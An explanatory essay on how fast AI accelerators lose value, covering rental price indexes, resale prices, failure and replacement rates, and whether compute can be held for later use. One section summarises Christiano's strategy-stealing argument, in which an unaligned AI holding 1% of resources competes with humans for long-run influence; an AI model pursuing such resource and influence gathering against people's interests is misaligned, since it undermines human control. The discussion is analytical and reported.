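# How fast AI chips lose value, and whether compute can be stored for later use

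## Chips, computing time and three ways to measure what is kept

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built for the calculations that artificial intelligence needs. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A leading chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and investors, accountants and engineers disagree about how many years it stays worth owning. The answer affects how profitable the AI industry looks. It also helps determine whether someone can acquire compute today and hold it, as people hold gold or land, for a purpose they will choose later.

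Compute means capacity to run calculations for AI, and a chip supplies it only when installed and running. Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* counts networking and data storage as part of compute, and the chips also need electricity and cooling. A data centre draws roughly twice as much power as the chips inside it, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI.

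### Chip generations and their owners

Nvidia launches a new generation of data-centre chips every two or three years. The most relevant to how AI hardware ages are the V100 (2017), the A100 (2020), the H100 (2022), the B200 (2024) and Rubin (2026). The V100 is now four generations old. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented it in May 2017 as the most advanced accelerator ever made, according to *Posts by Luke Durant*, a page on the company's developer blog.

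Nvidia sells Rubin chips in a system called Vera Rubin. As shipments began, the company expected $20 billion of sales in one quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. Park Ji-eun (2026) reported in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* that by 1 December 2026 Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month. The main version of the rack holds 72 GPUs, so this is about 72,000 chips a month.

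Buyers move quickly to each new generation of chips. By January 2026, less than four years after its launch, the H100 brought in under a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the B300, a later version of the B200, brought in most of that revenue, according to Epoch AI data reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The H100s already in data centres kept working, but people disagree about how much they are worth once buyers have moved on.

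Analysts add up chips of different ages by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same compute. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI, by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 scores about 2.3, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is rough because it uses only one specification, and Epoch AI cautions that chips have different strengths and weaknesses. Two holdings with the same total may not be equally good at a given job.

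Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which the industry calls hyperscalers, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The developers of the best-known AI models often rent from these companies. In December 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Both owned very little of that hardware and rented the rest from hyperscalers and from CoreWeave, a neocloud, meaning a younger company whose main business is renting out AI chips.

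The roles of owner, landlord and tenant often overlap. Meta owns a very large fleet and still rents from Google and CoreWeave. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers. SpaceX, which absorbed the AI developer xAI, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Ownership can also be partial, since outside investors hold a stake in some clusters and lenders hold others as collateral. The difference between owner and tenant is basic to keeping compute for later, because a tenant has a contract for some of a machine's time rather than the machine itself.

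### Computing time and the ways a chip loses value

The usual unit of that time is the GPU-hour, one chip running for one hour. Its market price is the chip's rent.

A chip is a stock, which its owner can count, sell or store. The computing time it delivers is a flow of at most 8,760 GPU-hours in a 365-day year. If the chip sits idle for a year, the owner still has the chip but can't carry the unused hours into the next year, just as an airline can't sell an empty seat after take-off. Idleness may reduce wear and so add a little running time at the end of the chip's life, but by then it will be competing with much better chips.

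Epoch AI notes that weeks or months can pass between the delivery of chips and the day they start running. If one month's output of 72,000 Rubin chips waited 30 days for installation, the buyers would lose about 52 million GPU-hours.

People use the word "depreciation" for several things that happen to a chip over time, and much confusion follows from mixing them up.

- **Wear** is physical. Parts fail, repairs take the machine offline, and eventually it stops for good.
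- **Obsolescence** is a loss of value caused by better alternatives. Nothing need happen to the chip itself. Nvidia rates Vera Rubin at ten times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model processes) for the same electricity as the system before it, Park reported. An older chip produces exactly what it produced before that launch, but a customer now has a reason to pay less for it.
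- **The accounting charge** is the part of the purchase price that a company records as an expense each year. Under straight-line depreciation the company picks a useful life and charges the same share of the cost in every year of it.

Suppose a company buys a chip for $30,000 and assigns it a useful life of five years. (These figures are invented.) In its first year the chip runs for 8,000 hours at a rent of $2.00 an hour and brings in $16,000. By its fourth year repairs have cut the running time to 7,600 hours and newer chips have pushed the rent down to $1.00, so it brings in $7,600. Of the $8,400 fall in annual income, $800 is due to wear, which is the 400 lost hours at the old rent. The other $7,600 is due to obsolescence, which is the $1.00 drop in rent over the remaining 7,600 hours.

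The accounting charge is $6,000 in both years. At the end of the third year, the chip's book value is $12,000, whether a buyer would pay $20,000 for it or $5,000. If the company had chosen a useful life of six years, the charge would have been $5,000 a year, even though the chip and its market would be the same.

Economic depreciation is the fall in an asset's market value or rent as it ages, including the effects of both wear and obsolescence. This is the loss that matters to someone who wants to keep compute, and the accounting depreciation charge is at best an estimate of it.

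### Why anyone would want to store compute

Most owners want their chips busy from the first day. The case for storing compute instead starts from the idea that it is a form of power. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares compute with oil and steel production capacity, which are also scarce, in few hands, open to government control, and useful to both economies and armies. The essay adds that compute may in time convert directly into many forms of cognitive labour, if companies succeed in building reliable AI agents. It also quotes a researcher's view that "owning more will always be good".

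Unlike oil, however, computing time can't be stored. It is more like the capacity of a steelworks, where an hour when the furnace sits idle is lost for good, although the steel made in a busy hour lasts for decades.

How much this matters depends on how long the holder means to wait, and one well-known line of argument in AI safety calls for a long wait. Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, imagined a world in which humans control 99% of all resources and unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals are not those of people, controls 1%. Jessica Taylor, another researcher, had argued that humans in this position can expect to end up with 99% of the influence over the long-run future. She divided the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group acquires influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each should end up with as much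 as the AI.

That condition is the strategy-stealing assumption. In Christiano's wording, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of "flexible influence". Influence is flexible when its holders can decide later what to do with it. Christiano thinks this flexibility is essential because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run. "Stealing" is a game theory term for one player using a strategy that the other could have used.

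Christiano takes the assumption seriously mainly because preferences have influence largely through the resources of those who hold them, and resource gathering is easy to copy. An aligned AI can do exactly what an unaligned one would do, but put the money into a different bank account. Christiano then lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. The most important is that people may learn to build capable AI before they learn to align it. Christiano concludes that the assumption "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on, and treats the possible failures as risks to study.

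Some readers were less willing to accept it as a default. Wei Dai, the most persistent critic in the replies, asked what happens if the user of an aligned AI doesn't realize that some kind of resource is valuable. A chess player may know that a superhuman opponent is taking better positions and still be unable to do the same. Christiano answered that a user who expects other agents' resources to prove more useful would want the AI to gather those. Both points apply to chips. A user with enough money can copy a rival's purchase of 10,000 GPUs, but it is harder to judge whether those GPUs are the right thing to hold for ten years, and the rival may not plan to hold them that long.

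A plan to gather resources now and decide later how to use them needs resources that will still be useful when the decision is made. Christiano does not say in the post how long the wait would be, but Dai quoted an earlier description of the approach as an interim solution until people had better-founded beliefs to act on, "say within 1000years". The V100 is nine years old. If new chips keep arriving at the present pace, even a twenty-year pause would outlast several generations of them.

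Christiano calculates that if the AI with 1% of resources spends all of it on influencing the future while humans spend only a tenth of theirs, the AI could end up with about 10% of the influence. (The exact figure is 1 ÷ 10.9, or 9.2%.) Christiano had in mind people who spend the rest on other things they care about. The result would be the same if humans saved everything in a form that lost nine tenths of its value before they used it, while the AI turned its resources into something that lost none. If both sides held the same decaying asset, their shares would not change.

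Neither the post nor the replies address whether the capacity to compute survives the wait. Christiano writes of money and resources in general and never mentions chips. The replies discuss computation as something people use up. Dai suggested that some highly consequential decisions may have to come early, as measured by how much computation people have done rather than by the date, so a long race for resources could itself be harmful. Lukas Finnveden replied that most computation is harmless in this respect. Working out a better cooling system for hardware, for instance, would not matter, but learning how other civilisations bargain might.

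### Work, buying power and share

Whether it survives depends on what the holder counts, and there are three reasonable things to count.

**Work** is the amount of calculation the holding can do, measured in H100-equivalents at a given moment or in GPU-hours over a period. Better software can produce better results from the same amount of calculation, so a holding that does a constant amount of work may still achieve more each year. IAPS gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that matched GPT-4, from 2023, at roughly a tenth of the training cost, thanks to more efficient algorithms and better chips.

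**Buying power** is what the holder could get in exchange: the rent the chips earn, or the price they would fetch.

**Share** is the holding's compute divided by the world's. When the world total grows and the holding does not, the holding's share falls, which is called dilution.

In this example, which also uses invented figures, an investor buys 1,000 H100s when the world has 10 million H100-equivalents. Over two years, 30 of the chips fail, the rent for an H100 rises from $2.00 to $2.50 an hour because demand grows faster than supply, and the world's total triples.

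| Yardstick | At purchase | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work (H100-equivalents) | 1,000 | 970 | −3% |
| Buying power (rent per hour with every working chip busy) | $2,000 | $2,425 | +21% |
| Share of the world's compute | 0.0100% | 0.0032% | −68% |

The investor has nearly the same machines and a higher income, but less than a third of the former share. If a glut had halved the rent to $1.00, buying power would be down by about half, while work and share would be the same as in the table.

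Which measure matters depends on the owner's plan. A laboratory with a fixed programme of experiments needs computing work, while a foundation that plans to sell its computing time to pay salaries needs buying power. Christiano's argument uses shares, 1% against 99%, but these are shares of all resources, and compute is only one of them. An investor whose share of compute has fallen by two thirds has also collected two years of rent, so how much influence they have left depends partly on what they bought with that money.

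## Measuring how fast a chip's earning power falls

A holding's buying power depends on the rent its chips can earn, and rent usually falls as chips age. Economists learned to measure this kind of decline by studying assets such as farm tractors and pickup trucks. The standard method comes from *The estimation of economic depreciation using vintage asset prices* (Hulten and Wykoff, 1981), which infers depreciation from what buyers pay for used assets. If a three-year-old machine sells for 15% less than a two-year-old machine of the same model on the same day, a year of age lowers the machine's price by 15%. Hulten and Wykoff fitted a flexible curve to such prices to test whether assets lose a fixed sum each year, a fixed percentage, or something else. They found that a fixed percentage was a reasonable approximation.

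The same arithmetic works for rents. If a chip earns R₀ an hour at first and R₁ an hour n years later, its annual rate of decline is

d = 1 − (R₁ ÷ R₀)^(1/n)

A rent that halves in three years has fallen by about 21% a year.

Analysts have to correct used prices, but mostly not rents, for machines that have been scrapped. *Structural Estimates of Depreciation*, a study based on auctions of used vans, points out that used prices come only from machines that somebody still wants, so analysts need separate estimates of how many survive. If owners have scrapped half of a batch and the rest sell for $2,000 each, the average machine in the original batch is worth $1,000.

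### Ageing and market swings

A single chip's rent, followed through time, mixes the effect of ageing with whatever is happening to the market as a whole. Dunn, Doms and colleagues (2004), in *How Fast Do Personal Computers Depreciate?*, separated the two. Write p(t, a) for the price, in year t, of a machine that is a years old. Then

p(t+1, a+1) ÷ p(t, a) = (1 − δ) × (1 + π)

Here δ is the discount for one more year of age between two machines priced on the same day, and π is the change over the year in the price of a machine of fixed age and quality, which economists call revaluation. Revaluation includes the effects of shortages and gluts, and the pressure that better new models put on the price of every existing one.

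In a worked example from Dunn and colleagues, a new PC costs $1,000 every year and loses 45% of its value in its first year, while progress makes PCs of a given quality 25% cheaper. That fall in price, called revaluation, accounts for 25 percentage points of the loss, which leaves about 20 for age. This split is approximate, and the exact formula gives 27% for age. Using nearly 13,000 used-PC prices from 1985 to 2002, they found that a PC lost roughly half its remaining value each year, and that revaluation caused most of the loss, especially early on.

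With AI chips, age in the strict sense hardly affects rent. A tenant has little reason to care whether a working H100 entered service in 2023 or 2025. So people compare generations instead, an A100 against an H100 on the same day. A shortage that lifts every rent by 40% leaves the ratio between the two unchanged, which makes the comparison cleaner than a price series. It also answers a different question, because it measures how far the old design lags behind the new one. An owner's income follows that gap only if the newest chip always rents for the same amount, like the PC that always costs $1,000. In general,

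old chip's rent = (old chip's rent ÷ newest chip's rent) × newest chip's rent

and since 2023 both terms on the right have moved a great deal.

### Rents from 2023 to late 2026

The best-known figure for the H100 is a fall in its rental price from more than $8 an hour at its peak to around $2.50 in 2025, cited by Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (December 2025). Customers who signed one-year contracts paid far less than $8. The research firm SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 GPU providers, renters and other market participants, and the price history published with its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts one-year H100 contracts at $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the price of these contracts fell to a low of $1.70 in October 2025, then rose almost 40%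 to $2.35 by March 2026.

H100 rents stayed high in late 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that an index of completed rentals at neoclouds stood at $2.74 an hour on 16 October. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported that H100 rents were still rising in the last week of November.

Fewer people track the rental price of the A100. On 17 December 2025 it rented for $1.35, compared with $2.10 for the H100, according to data from the index maker Silicon Data cited by Princeton CITP. Its rent rose during 2026, as did those of the H100 and B200, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA A100, H100 and B200 rental prices rise* (2026).

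The B200's rent has swung the most. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, tracked it on an index from the company Ornn. When the chip reached the rental market in September 2025, it rented for well above the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. By November, new supply had shrunk that premium to $0.28. The B200's spot rent rose from $2.31 in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. On 28 November, EconoTimes gave an "implied" rental price of $9.52.

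### Why the indexes disagree

These B200 figures include at least three kinds of price. Digital Citizen reported that a B200 cost slightly less than $5 an hour in January 2026. Ornn's index was less than half that in early March. At about the same time, SemiAnalysis found customers competing to pay $14 for spot capacity at Amazon.

- **Advertised on-demand prices** are what a provider posts for anyone who wants a chip now. Providers seldom change them. When demand rises, the chips fill up first and the price jumps later, so a chart of posted prices is flat for months and then has a step in it. Once everything has sold out, the posted price is one at which nobody can rent.
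- **Spot prices** clear leftover capacity from day to day. They move first and furthest. Tunguz reckons that they lead contract prices by about 90 days.
- **Contract prices** come out of private negotiation, usually for terms of six months or more and often with a quarter of the money paid in advance. Most of the rental business happens here, but hardly any of these prices appear in public.

In mid-October the median advertised H100 rate was $3.53, 29% above the $2.74 that neocloud customers were paying. EconoTimes warned against comparing the two figures directly because their samples and dates differ.

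An index maker also has to choose weights. SemiAnalysis publishes a composite for the H100 that combines contract surveys with posted and market prices, and it gives hyperscale clouds more weight than neoclouds. Between October 2025 and March 2026, this composite fell from $2.84 to $2.80, so it did not reflect the 38% rise in the firm's one-year contract price over the same period.

Rents also depend on contract length, and the effect has changed over time. In April 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that long contracts were not always cheaper than on-demand rental, because some companies would pay extra to be sure of having chips later. By October, long contracts were much cheaper than short ones. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months were earning about $40 million a year per megawatt of capacity, against $9.7 million to $18.7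 million for five-year contracts. If the best-paid five-year contract simply averages a rent that starts at $40 million and falls by the same percentage each year, that fall is about 39% a year. This overstates the decline the market expects, because some of the long contracts were signed before rents rose in 2026 and landlords accept less in return for income they can borrow against. Still, landlords who lock in less than half of today's rate for five years probably do not expect today's rate to last.

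Nearly everyone who publishes GPU rents has a financial interest in the market. SemiAnalysis connects AI labs with landlords and sells the fuller version of its data. Its *How to Price a GPU Loan* tells lenders that there are "very few well-constructed price indices" besides SemiAnalysis' own. Silicon Data sells a family of indexes and has Bank of America and Citi as investors, according to its *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*. Another index maker, Compute Desk, will supply the benchmarks for GPU futures that Nodal Exchange (2026) plans to list.

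These interests differ, because a broker benefits from urgency and a futures exchange from volatility. The price level on any one index deserves some suspicion, but the evidence for the direction of prices is stronger. In SemiAnalysis' survey, one-year H100 contracts cost more in April 2026 than at the end of 2025, and market data cited by Digital Citizen show hourly H100 rates rising from just under $2 at the start of 2026 towards $3 later in the year.

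### One example, worked both ways

SemiAnalysis' composites cover both the H100 and the B200, so both calculations can use one source. The H100 rented for $6.62 in the second half of 2023, when it was Nvidia's newest data-centre chip, and for $2.82 by spring 2026. That is a fall of 57%, or 29% a year.

In spring 2026, the B200, launched two years after the H100, rented for $3.68. The H100 rented for 23% less, or 12% less for each year between the two launches.

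The rent of the newest chip fell from $6.62 to $3.68, or 56% of its earlier level, and the H100 rented for 77% of that lower price. The H100 therefore still earned 43% of its 2023 rent (0.56 × 0.77). More of the loss came from the fall in the newest chip's rent, after the severe shortage of 2023 eased, than from the H100 being a generation behind.

Later in 2026 the pattern reversed, and the H100 aged faster by the same-day measure even though its owners were collecting more rent. In August the median posted price was $3.38 for an H100 and $6.22 for a B200, according to a monthly index of 69 providers cited by Akash Network (2026), which runs a marketplace for computing capacity. At those prices the H100 earned 46% less than the B200, or 26% less for each year between them. Tunguz found the same pattern within a single index. The H200 rented for nearly as much as the B200 in November 2025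 but for 36% less by late April, even though H200 rents had risen. A same-day comparison removes price swings that affect all chips equally, but not the effect of a shortage that is worse for new chips than for old ones.

| What is compared | Figures | Decline per year |
|---|---|---|
| H100 composite, late 2023 to spring 2026 | $6.62 → $2.82 | 29% |
| H100 one-year contract, early 2023 to October 2025 | $3.05 → $1.70 | 21% |
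| H100 one-year contract, early 2023 to April 2026 | $3.05 → $2.40 | 8% |
| A100 against H100, 17 December 2025 | $1.35 against $2.10 | 20% |
| H100 against B200, composites, spring 2026 | $2.82 against $3.68 | 12% |
| H100 against B200, posted prices, August 2026 | $3.38 against $6.22 | 26% |

The contract figures are midpoints of SemiAnalysis's ranges, and the comparisons between chips assume two years between generations. The second and third rows differ only in that one ends six months later, yet the rate drops from 21% to 8%. A single rate from so short a history may mislead anyone planning to hold chips for several years. Rates so far have been roughly 10% to 30% a year, but the early years of a chip released during a shortage may not be a good guide to how fast the next one will lose earning power.

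### What used chips sell for

Resale prices seem to fall much faster. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built the DumpsterCluster, a working cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, and collected used prices. A V100 with 16 gigabytes of memory cost $10,000 at launch, but by March 2026 it sold for about $60 when bought in bulk. That is a decline of 48% a year, close to the rate for PCs. An A100 with 40 gigabytes had fallen from $12,000 to about $1,900, or 27% a year.

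Cao and colleagues fitted this curve to the prices:

P(t) = P₀ × e^(−(t/τ)^β)

P₀ is the launch price, t is the number of months since release, τ sets the time scale, and β sets the shape. If β were 1, the chip would lose the same percentage of its value every month. The fitted values are β = 2.43 and τ = 48.3 months for the V100, and β = 4.66 and τ = 61.7 months for the A100. The paper concludes that chips lose value at an increasing rate as they get older.

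The curve fits the data nearly perfectly, but there is little data. There are no used prices for the first three or four years, when the chips are still running in large data centres, so the launch price is the only data point for the early part of the curve. The curve implies that an A100 keeps 92% of its launch price after three years, but nobody observed that. The V100 curve gives about $715 for May 2024, when the team was paying $215. Part of that gap could be because the curve is based on eBay listings, which may be higher than bulk prices. The loss of value may really accelerate, but I would trust the individual prices more than the formula.

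Resale prices are also strangely low compared with rents. An A100 rented continuously at $1.35 an hour grosses its $1,900 resale price in less than two months. Elsewhere in their paper, Cao and colleagues price a used A100 at $5,800, probably for the version with twice the memory, and a used H100 at $18,500. Even that H100 would gross $18,500 in eleven months at the March 2026 contract rate.

Part of the explanation is that the rent covers the server, the network, the building, the electricity and the hours when nobody is renting, as well as the chip. In the DumpsterCluster, the cards cost $7,680 out of a total of about $22,000, even though every other part was second-hand too.

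Diewert's *Issues in the Measurement of Capital Services, Depreciation, Asset Price Changes* shows that, in theory, any one of rents, resale prices and depreciation rates by age is enough to work out the other two, but only under assumptions about interest rates and expected price changes. A rent is the price of using a chip for an hour now, while a resale price reflects everything a buyer expects the chip to earn before it stops being worth running.

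A chip that earns $3,000 a year after costs and has four years left is worth $12,000 (invented figures again, and ignoring interest). If a shortage doubles its net income for one year only, its value rises by 25%, to $15,000. If buyers instead decide that the chip has only two years left, its value halves while its rent stays the same. Rent is the better guide for someone who wants to hold chips and use them, while resale price is better for someone who may need to sell the whole holding at short notice.

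### Why rents rose in 2026

H100 rents rose as the Blackwell chips, the B200 and its relatives, arrived in volume. Before late 2025, most people in the market had expected rents to fall because the new chips were cheaper to run. SemiAnalysis gives several reasons for the rise.

Demand rose first, partly because AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps and often work in groups, use far more computing time than a chatbot answering a question. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in one quarter, from $9 billion to over $30 billion, largely because of its coding agent. Popular open models and tools for generating images and video also increased demand.

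Supply then failed to keep up, partly because memory became more expensive. Contract prices for two common types were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost, and some operators delayed or dropped new data centres in response. By spring, tenants had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. AI labs also renewed the leases on their old H100 clusters, some at the rate they had agreed two or three years before, which kept those chips off the market.

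Better models and software also helped old chips. An hour on an H100 can now run a much more capable model than it could in 2023, so a customer may be willing to pay more for it. In an extreme case of what software can do, the DumpsterCluster, Cao and colleagues wrote their own program to split a model across many V100s, layer by layer, so that the slow links between the cards mattered less. Per dollar spent on buying the whole system, the second-hand cluster delivered about 0.07 tokens a second on a model with 70 billion parameters, against 0.06 for a new B200 system. On a model with 8 billion parameters, it delivered about twelve times as many per dollar as the new system. These figures leave out electricity, which reduces the advantage.

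New models can also reduce the value of old chips relative to newer ones. Tunguz noticed that B200 rents tended to jump around the time major models were released, and argued that GPT-5.5's longer context window needs memory that only Blackwell provides. This would help explain why the gap between B200 and H200 rents widened while both were rising.

### The argument from collapsing rents

In December 2025, near the bottom of the market, Kshirsagar used rents to challenge Nvidia's main argument for long chip lives. Nvidia had argued that as chips age, they move from training the best models to running finished ones and then to general scientific computing, with willing buyers at each stage. Kshirsagar replied that the later stages had too few buyers for the number of ageing chips. He compared the effect of each new generation on old chips to that of Tesla's price cuts on used Teslas, which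 then lost 25% to 30% of their value a year. If there were enough buyers for older chips, rents should reflect it, but he wrote that H100 and A100 rents had both collapsed to running costs plus a small margin. Once Blackwell chips were plentiful, he added, H100s in data centres short of power would become untenable "at any rental price".

Even then, the evidence was weaker than it looked. The 70% fall is measured from a peak of $8 that customers on one-year contracts never paid. Their prices fell about 44%. The A100 also rented for 36% less than the H100, which is a fairly clear gap between generations.

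Later prices went against him. H100 rents rose even though Blackwell chips did become the bulk of Nvidia's AI sales. In September 2026, SemiAnalysis' ratings of companies that rent out GPUs, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), reported that GPU supply had "gone to zero".

The rise did not test his central mechanism, a glut, because a shortage keeps every rung of the ladder full, whether or not the ladder would hold in normal times. The first signs of slack appeared only in late November, when The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. In December, its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who described startups that had signed up for too much capacity. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut its Blackwell rent from $15.50 an hour to about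 $11 as Anthropic handed back chips. Yet the B200 and the H100 both rose on the index that same week.

The main thing to watch is tenants' own income. Prices for AI tokens fell during 2026 while GPU rents climbed. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the fall in token prices to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. In November, paid token use grew by 79% in a month but the average price dropped by 39%, so spending rose by only 8%, after rising 40% in October (EconoTimes, *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November*, 2026). Growth of 8% a month would still multiply spending two and a half times in a year. If spending growth slows much further while new chips keep arriving, old chips will have to compete for tenants again, and H100 owners will lose whatever part of their 2026 rent was due to the shortage.

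## Estimating how long a chip runs and when it is switched off

A chip's physical life is how long it keeps working, and its economic life is how long it earns more than it costs to keep running where it is. The claim that AI chips last only one to three years usually fails to distinguish the two. Repair logs provide evidence of physical life, while economic life depends on rents, electricity costs and what else the owner could do with the same space and power.

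### Stoppages and dead chips

The most quoted failure figures come from Meta. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company's paper on its Llama 3 language models, reports 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and faulty GPU memory caused 72, in the breakdown given by 3DTested. Scaled up to a year, that gives

(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) = 9.1%

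(The published share for faulty GPUs is 30.1%, but 148 is 35% of 419. If the percentage is right and the count is wrong, the annual figure is about 8%.)

Meta's 9% is based on interruptions to a job, though many people read it as the share of chips that fail permanently each year. Chips that train a large model work in lockstep, so one fault stops all 16,384, and the engineers restart from the last saved copy of the model. The faulty machine may need a new part or only a reboot. Meta still spent more than 90% of the 54 days on useful training, and only three of the incidents needed much manual work.

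Failures can far outnumber dead chips. ByteDance logged 38,236 explicit failures in three months on a cluster of 9,600 GPUs, yet the cluster spent 97% of that time training, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). If each failure had been a dead chip, ByteDance would have had to replace the whole cluster about four times.

Meta's own rate has also fallen. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with about 3.8 for the Llama 3 job, assuming eight GPUs per server. Faulty GPU computation fell from the top cause to the fourth after Meta fixed specific faults and began isolating faulty chips faster. Memory is now the top cause. The calculation that gave 9% for Llama 3 gives about 3% for this job.

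Some of the remaining causes had little to do with chips wearing out. A firmware bug locked solid-state drives into read-only mode, and rebooting fixed most operating system faults. Seven faulty machines caused all 37 interruptions from numerical errors, so a count of interruptions can include the same machine many times.

### How many chips owners actually replace

The number of GPUs an operator has replaced is a better guide to physical life. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) gives that number for Delta, a research system at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. Delta's 448 A100s logged 14,821 critical errors in 895 days, and the staff replaced four, all because they would no longer start. Its 608 H100s logged 1,821 critical errors in 146 days, and the staff replaced two, both for memory faults.

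Many of the errors were not really caused by the hardware. The most common type on both chips can come from a user's program trying to access memory it isn't allowed to use. Errors also cluster, and in Cui, Ranjan and colleagues' (2025) *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, which also covers Delta's testing phase, one GPU produced 99% of the errors in one serious memory category.

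The memory faults show one way a chip can wear out. When a row of memory cells goes bad, the GPU substitutes a spare row at its next reset. Both the A100 and the H100 allow up to 512 substitutions, although the H100s on Delta have 2.4 times as much memory. Once a chip runs out of usable spares, it can't replace the next bad row. Cui and colleagues saw eight failed substitutions on the H100s within five months and none on the A100s in two and a half years. The H100s were more reliable in most other respects.

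The H100 is too new to have long-term reliability records, but older machines have them. *Blue Waters System and Component Reliability*, by Bode, King and colleagues, reports that NCSA replaced 123 of the 4,228 Nvidia K20X GPUs in its Blue Waters supercomputer in more than eight years. Nearly a third of GPU faults required a replacement, and a reboot fixed the rest. In the early years, technicians replaced every ordinary processor that seemed to have failed. Most of the removed processors worked when tested, so from 2017 technicians tried a reboot first. They confirmed 140 of 1,525 apparent processor failures.

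Titan, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had much more trouble with its 18,688 GPUs, although they were the same model as those in Blue Waters and many came from the same manufacturing batch. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, which analyses more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation, describes three rounds of rework on the GPUs and links their reliability to how well the machine removed heat. Nearly identical chips can therefore last for quite different lengths of time under different owners.

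A cluster that Cao and colleagues built from second-hand V100s provides a small test of how reliable used chips are. They recorded 58 incidents in a year, 50 of which needed only a reset. The other eight were hardware failures, in five processors, two network cards and one GPU.

| Fleet | GPUs | Time observed | GPUs replaced | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Waters, K20X | 4,228 | over 8 years | 123 | 0.4% |
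| Delta, A100 | 448 | 895 days | 4 | 0.4% |
| Delta, H100 | 608 | 146 days | 2 | 0.8% |
| Second-hand cluster, V100 | 128 | 1 year | 1 | 0.8% |

These rates are all far below 9%, but they probably understate how often chips fail. Delta's operators removed bad hardware during testing, before the count began, and Cao and colleagues stress-tested their V100s and rejected the weak ones. Delta's GPUs are liquid-cooled and were busy only 41% to 51% of the time, which is less demanding than a training run at Meta. The H100 figure is based on only two replacements, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3% from sampling error alone.

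Reliability engineers expect failure rates to follow a "bathtub" curve, high at first, then low for years, then rising as parts wear out. Cui and colleagues saw the early drop on Delta and no clear trend afterwards. On Blue Waters, GPU faults became somewhat more frequent in the later years. The fault rate stayed about the same when the workload changed in 2020 and the GPUs had much less to do, so Bode and colleagues attributed the faults to age rather than load. The rate was still low enough for the centre to plan on several more years of operation.

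If chips fail at a constant 0.8% a year, 92% of them still work after ten years. Their owner is more likely to run short of other parts. The maker of the Blue Waters supercomputer had stopped stocking parts for it, so the centre that ran it kept complete racks retired by other customers for spares.

Faults also waste computing time, and larger jobs lose a larger share of it. A GPU node on Delta was out of service for an average of nine or ten minutes a day. Meta's 32,000-GPU job lost 3% to 5% of its time. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes and a restart time of 10 minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for training. Their new method restarts only the group of chips where the fault occurred, which raises this to 80%. An ageing fleet is therefore best suited to small, independent jobs.

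### Where "one to three years" comes from

Kshirsagar wrote in *Lifespan of AI Chips* (October 2025) that technical analyses had "converged" on a useful life of one to three years. The only such analysis he describes is a remark by an unnamed Google architect, who said that GPUs that are busy 60% to 70% of the time last one or two years, or three at most, because of heat and electrical stress.

Goedecke, a software engineer, doubts that the architect was reporting data. He argues that people giving this kind of expert opinion have an incentive to sound confident, and that someone who knew how often GPUs failed in Google's data centres would probably have given the rate.

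The remark is also hard to reconcile with Meta's figures. If every one of the 220 GPU and memory stoppages in the Llama 3 run had destroyed a chip, the failure rate would have been 9% a year. At that rate, three quarters of the chips would still be working after three years, and half after a little more than seven. Three years could be the maximum only if chips started failing much faster in their second and third years, and none of the fleets above shows such an increase.

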